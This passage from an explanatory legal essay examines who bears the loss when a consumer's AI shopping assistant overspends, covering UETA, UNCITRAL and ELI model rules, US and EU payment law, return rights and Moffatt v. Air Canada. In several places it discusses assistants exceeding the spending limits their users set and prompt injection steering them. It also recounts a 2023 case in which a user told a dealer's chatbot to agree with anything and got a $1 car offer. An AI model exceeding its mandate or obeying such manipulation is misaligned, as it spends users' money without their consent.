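On either view, she is better off if the shop can see the cap. A shop that has received a signed mandate for up to $500 cannot reasonably believe that the assistant may spend $700, and it should notice the mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organizations check an agent's mandate whenever it makes a request, and refuse or ask the customer if she never authorized the request. The outcome is less clear if the shop could have checked a mandate but didn't. A court would probably consider whether similar shops usually check.

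Even when a contract binds the user, she may owe less than the full price. If she refuses to pay and the shop resells the laptop for $650, the shop can normally claim the $50 shortfall and its expenses.

### Rules for contracts made by software

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state has enacted except New York, which has its own statute. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The user therefore can't escape the $700 deal just because she never saw it. Section 14 leaves the effect of her private cap to ordinary contract law.

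Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake she makes while dealing with somebody else's software, such as ordering 11 laptops instead of one, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used them. A user whose own assistant orders 11 laptops probably doesn't qualify, because she made no mistake in dealing with the seller's software. Even someone who typed the wrong number herself usually loses the protection if the software showed her a confirmation screen.

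The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that Article 7 attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system to take that action, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. Article 7 does not replace the law of agency, and liability still depends on other rules.

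Article 8, which is optional even for countries that adopt the rest, prevents a seller from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known that she did not expect it. The private $500 cap would not help her, because $700 is an ordinary price and the shop had no reason to suspect anything. She would have a much better case if the shop had been told about the cap, or if the assistant had offered $7,000.

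The guide extends Article 8 to programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could cover some prompt-injection attacks. But the user must still meet both conditions, and the one about her own expectations may become harder to meet. As more published tests show assistants exceeding their limits, a seller can more easily argue that she should have expected this. The Model Law also does not address any claim she has against the assistant's supplier.

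### A right to stop the contract

In May 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent organization of lawyers and scholars, published model rules for consumers' digital assistants, which are also proposals for legislation. Article 6 would require suppliers to let the consumer confirm a contract (prior approval), object to it (a veto window) or opt out entirely, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

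Article 22 would limit how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own when those actions deviate from reasonable expectations. This might release the laptop buyer even though the shop could not see her cap. At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang worried about fairness to traders in such cases, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions may go too far and discourage innovation. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties, so the shop might not have to bear the loss alone.

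Businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved, would require each business to set its system's limits to match those in the contract. The draft also offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". If a company's purchasing system had a private $500 cap but agreed to pay $700, the result would depend on which definition the contract used.

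| What counts as unexpected | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An action outside the limits written into the contract | The company must pay, unless the contract also contains the cap |
| An action that the parties could not reasonably have expected | Uncertain, because $700 is an ordinary price |
| An action outside the limits the company set in its system, in line with the contract | The company may escape, and the seller bears the loss |

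Under one version of the draft, the company would also have to tell the seller promptly that it rejects the deal, or remain bound by it. Another version allows the company to object but leaves the outcome to both parties, so a seller who likes the price could refuse to cancel the deal.

### Getting the money back in the United States

Whether the user can recover her money from her bank or card company depends largely on how she paid. She may succeed or fail whether or not the contract binds her.

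Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, is the hardest on the consumer. It often limits her loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reports it promptly. But under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives another person access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A legal briefing on Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Turning the assistant off in its own app would probably not end her liability, because the bank would not know.

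By contrast, if a thief tricks the user into revealing her password, a transfer he makes counts as unauthorized. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the attacker never gets the password but steers an assistant that the user willingly gave it to.

With a credit card, Regulation Z generally limits her loss from unauthorized use to $50. The limit applies only if whoever made the charge had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and she got no benefit from it. An assistant with her stored card may well have apparent authority to spend $700, and if the laptop arrives, she has received something for the money. She can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This right would help if the laptop arrived with half the promised memory, but it is not meant for buyers who merely regret the price.

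The Mondaq briefing predicts that some users will dispute purchases they merely regret by claiming delivery problems. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor. A credit card therefore gives the user a better chance of recovering her money than a debit card does, partly at the expense of shops that did nothing wrong.

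Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs most business payments. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code for each order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour even an unauthorized order. An exception protects customers when an outsider gained access through a source the customer didn't control, but it is unlikely to cover the customer's own AI assistant.

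Article 4A also gives customers a reason to tell the bank about a limit. To hold the customer to an unauthorized order under this rule, the bank must have followed any recorded instruction that restricts which orders it may accept. If a company sets a $10,000 limit only in its assistant's prompt and the assistant sends $25,000, the company will probably bear the loss. If the company had also given the bank that limit in writing, the bank could not rely on the security procedure to excuse accepting the order.

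### Payment checks in the European Union

EU law requires more checks before many payments. Under the Second Payment Services Directive, a bank normally has to confirm two of three things when a customer pays online: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The resulting code works only for one amount and one payee, so an assistant can't use her approval of a €500 payment to make a €700 one.

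Banks may skip customer authentication for some payments, including many under €30 and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. A merchant can also collect later payments under an agreement the customer authenticated at the start. These are the cases where an assistant is most likely to pay without involving the customer.

If the bank did not require the check and the payment was unauthorized, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. But the bank may argue that she authorized the payment when she gave the assistant its task. Busch lists as an open question whether the existing rules on unauthorized payments are adequate. The directive also gives the customer eight weeks to claim a refund of some authorized payments collected by a merchant, if she did not agree to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help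 someone who let an assistant start a subscription without fixing the price.

The order itself may also not be binding. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must get the consumer's explicit acknowledgement that she has to pay, usually through a clearly labelled button. Otherwise the contract does not bind her. Busch points out that some agents exchange data directly with the shop without using a button, and that it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer. If it can't, many users could back out of their assistants' purchases, which would give shops a strong reason to turn assistants away.

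### Sending the purchase back

The easiest remedy is often to return the goods without arguing about who authorized what. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases from businesses within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The seller refunds the price and standard delivery, and the buyer usually pays the return postage. A user in the EU who bought the laptop from an online shop could return it even if her assistant had full authority to buy it.

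There are important exceptions:

- Flights and other passenger transport.
- Hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for particular dates.
- Personalized goods and food that spoils quickly.
- Sealed hygiene products that she has opened.
- Downloads that began with her agreement, once she has acknowledged that she loses the right.

So the right covers the wrong shoes but not the main parts of a non-refundable holiday, where a mistake may cost her most. A shop can also reduce the refund if she uses the goods more than is needed to inspect them.

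Since June 2026, traders have had to provide an online withdrawal function wherever the right of withdrawal applies. Busch raises the possibility of a version that software can use, so an assistant that bought the wrong item could also cancel the purchase. The user might still need to notice the mistake within the 14-day withdrawal period.

American law has no general equivalent for online purchases, but it does have a rule for flights to, from or within the United States. When someone books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either let her cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or let her hold the fare for 24 hours without paying. If the airline offers refunds, she has a day to notice that her assistant booked a flight to the wrong city and cancel it.

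### How companies allocate the risk now

Many companies use their terms to put the risk on the customer. Amazon's conditions of use, for example, have long made customers accept responsibility for all activity under their account. Such a clause does not mention AI, but a customer who gives an assistant her password will find it hard to argue that the assistant's orders are not hers. European rules on unfair contract terms may limit such clauses.

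The assistant may also accept new terms the user has never read. Earp-Thomas (2026), in *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, advises merchants to make sure a human agrees to their terms or to get proof that the user authorized the agent to accept them. Otherwise, the clause a merchant relies on to hold the user responsible could itself be in dispute.

Merchants can also try to pass the loss to the agent's supplier. The Mondaq briefing notes that large merchants can do this by contract, while small ones often lack the bargaining power. Whether the user or the supplier bears the loss depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. The briefing gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every condition she set, but she could reasonably argue that she obviously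 wanted a journey she could complete.

According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet make the merchant responsible for delivery and returns and keep the usual card protections. She argues that these terms do not settle who bears the loss from an agent's poor judgment.

Some banks avoid the problem by letting other companies' agents read account information but not move money. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab do this. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorized agent logins each week. The report comes from a small trade site, and the number does not show how many of those agents were acting for the account's owner.

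Blocking agents can protect a bank's customers, since under Regulation E someone who shares her credentials may bear the whole loss. It also protects the bank from disputes and competitors. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a platform's power to exclude agents can discourage people from developing useful ones. Letting users admit any agent creates the opposite problem, because an agent's supplier does not bear all the harm it may cause to others. Zhang and Xu therefore favour guaranteed access for agents that meet standards on authorization, security and record-keeping. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate how real banks or customers would behave.

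A virtual card with its own spending limit, list of merchants and expiry date would be a simpler compromise. Cross reports that the payments processor FIS has recommended such cards for agents. If the laptop buyer had given her assistant a card limited to $500, the $700 payment would have failed. The shop might still claim that she agreed to buy the laptop, but she would have the money during the dispute.

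### When the assistant belongs to the company

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case of the bereaved passenger and the airline's chatbot, was about the reverse situation. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told customers.

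The chatbot's answer had also linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02.

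The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also concerned information given carelessly, so it does not mean that companies must honour every deal their chatbots offer. In 2023, a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with anything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He would have struggled to argue that he reasonably believed the offer.

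Users have less control over their assistants than Air Canada had over its chatbot, so it may be less fair to hold them responsible in the same way. Air Canada chose its chatbot, put it in front of customers and could have tested or corrected its answers. The laptop buyer can set a cap and read the screen, but she can't retrain the model. Wagman suggests placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. She compares this to the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made companies that had not adopted the technology pay for some kinds of fraud.

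Under Wagman's rule, the supplier should probably pay if its assistant exceeded a clear $500 cap, and the shop should pay if it received the cap and charged $700 anyway. If the user said only "get me a decent laptop", she should probably bear the loss. The rule would give each party a reason to prevent the mistakes it can control, but it is a proposal, and a court today might decide differently.

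### What a careless approval gives up

Suppose the assistant shows the user the $700 price before it buys, and she taps "approve" without reading it. Her approval usually gives the assistant actual authority to spend $700, and her earlier cap no longer helps her. She will also struggle to argue that the purchase was unexpected, or that the supplier should pay because its assistant did not follow her instructions.

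She keeps any right to return the laptop, can still complain if it arrives broken, and may have a claim if the screen misled her. CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that in the United Kingdom, an agent that proposes a purchase must show the product's main features, the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. If the screen left out a $60 delivery charge, her approval is poor evidence that she agreed to pay it.

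Whether the approval step leaves her worse off depends on how many bad purchases it stops and how much she could have recovered without it. Let L be the loss from a bad purchase and c her catch rate. Let r be the share of the loss she would expect to recover if she had never approved the purchase, and s the share she would recover after approving it. Without an approval step, each bad purchase costs her (1 − r) × L. With one, the average cost is (1 − c) × (1 − s) × L. The approval step leaves her worse off when

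(1 − c) × (1 − s) > 1 − r.

If approval removes every chance of recovery, s is zero and the condition becomes c < r. Suppose a bad purchase costs $200 and she would otherwise expect to recover 30% of it. Without an approval step, she loses an average of $140. At a catch rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, an approval step raises her average loss to about $173. At 60%, the catch rate in Yan's study of everyday errands, it lowers her average loss to $80.

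Careless approval can be worse than no approval, but only when a customer gives up a chance of recovering her money by approving. If she lets an assistant pay by debit card in the United States, she may have little chance of that anyway, so even occasional attention helps. An EU customer whose bank skipped its security check may have much more to lose by approving, as may a customer whose shop had received her $500 spending cap. If she could otherwise expect to recover 90% of the loss, the approval step would have to stop more than 90% of bad purchases to be worth having. It would be safer for the shop's software to refuse a $700 order automatically than to ask her to approve it.

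Suppliers benefit from approval steps even when users catch almost no mistakes. The Mondaq briefing recommends requiring approval for risky transactions, and keeping detailed records of what the user authorized, as part of a company's legal defence. A supplier could therefore reduce its losses by sending more approval requests, although approval fatigue makes each one less useful to the user. EU payment law partly limits this, because a bank's record that someone used a card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment.

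A user can also approve a purchase after the fact through her conduct. If she discovers the $700 charge, understands what happened and keeps using the laptop, a court may well conclude that she has accepted the deal. If she wants her money back, she should object at once and leave the laptop in its box.
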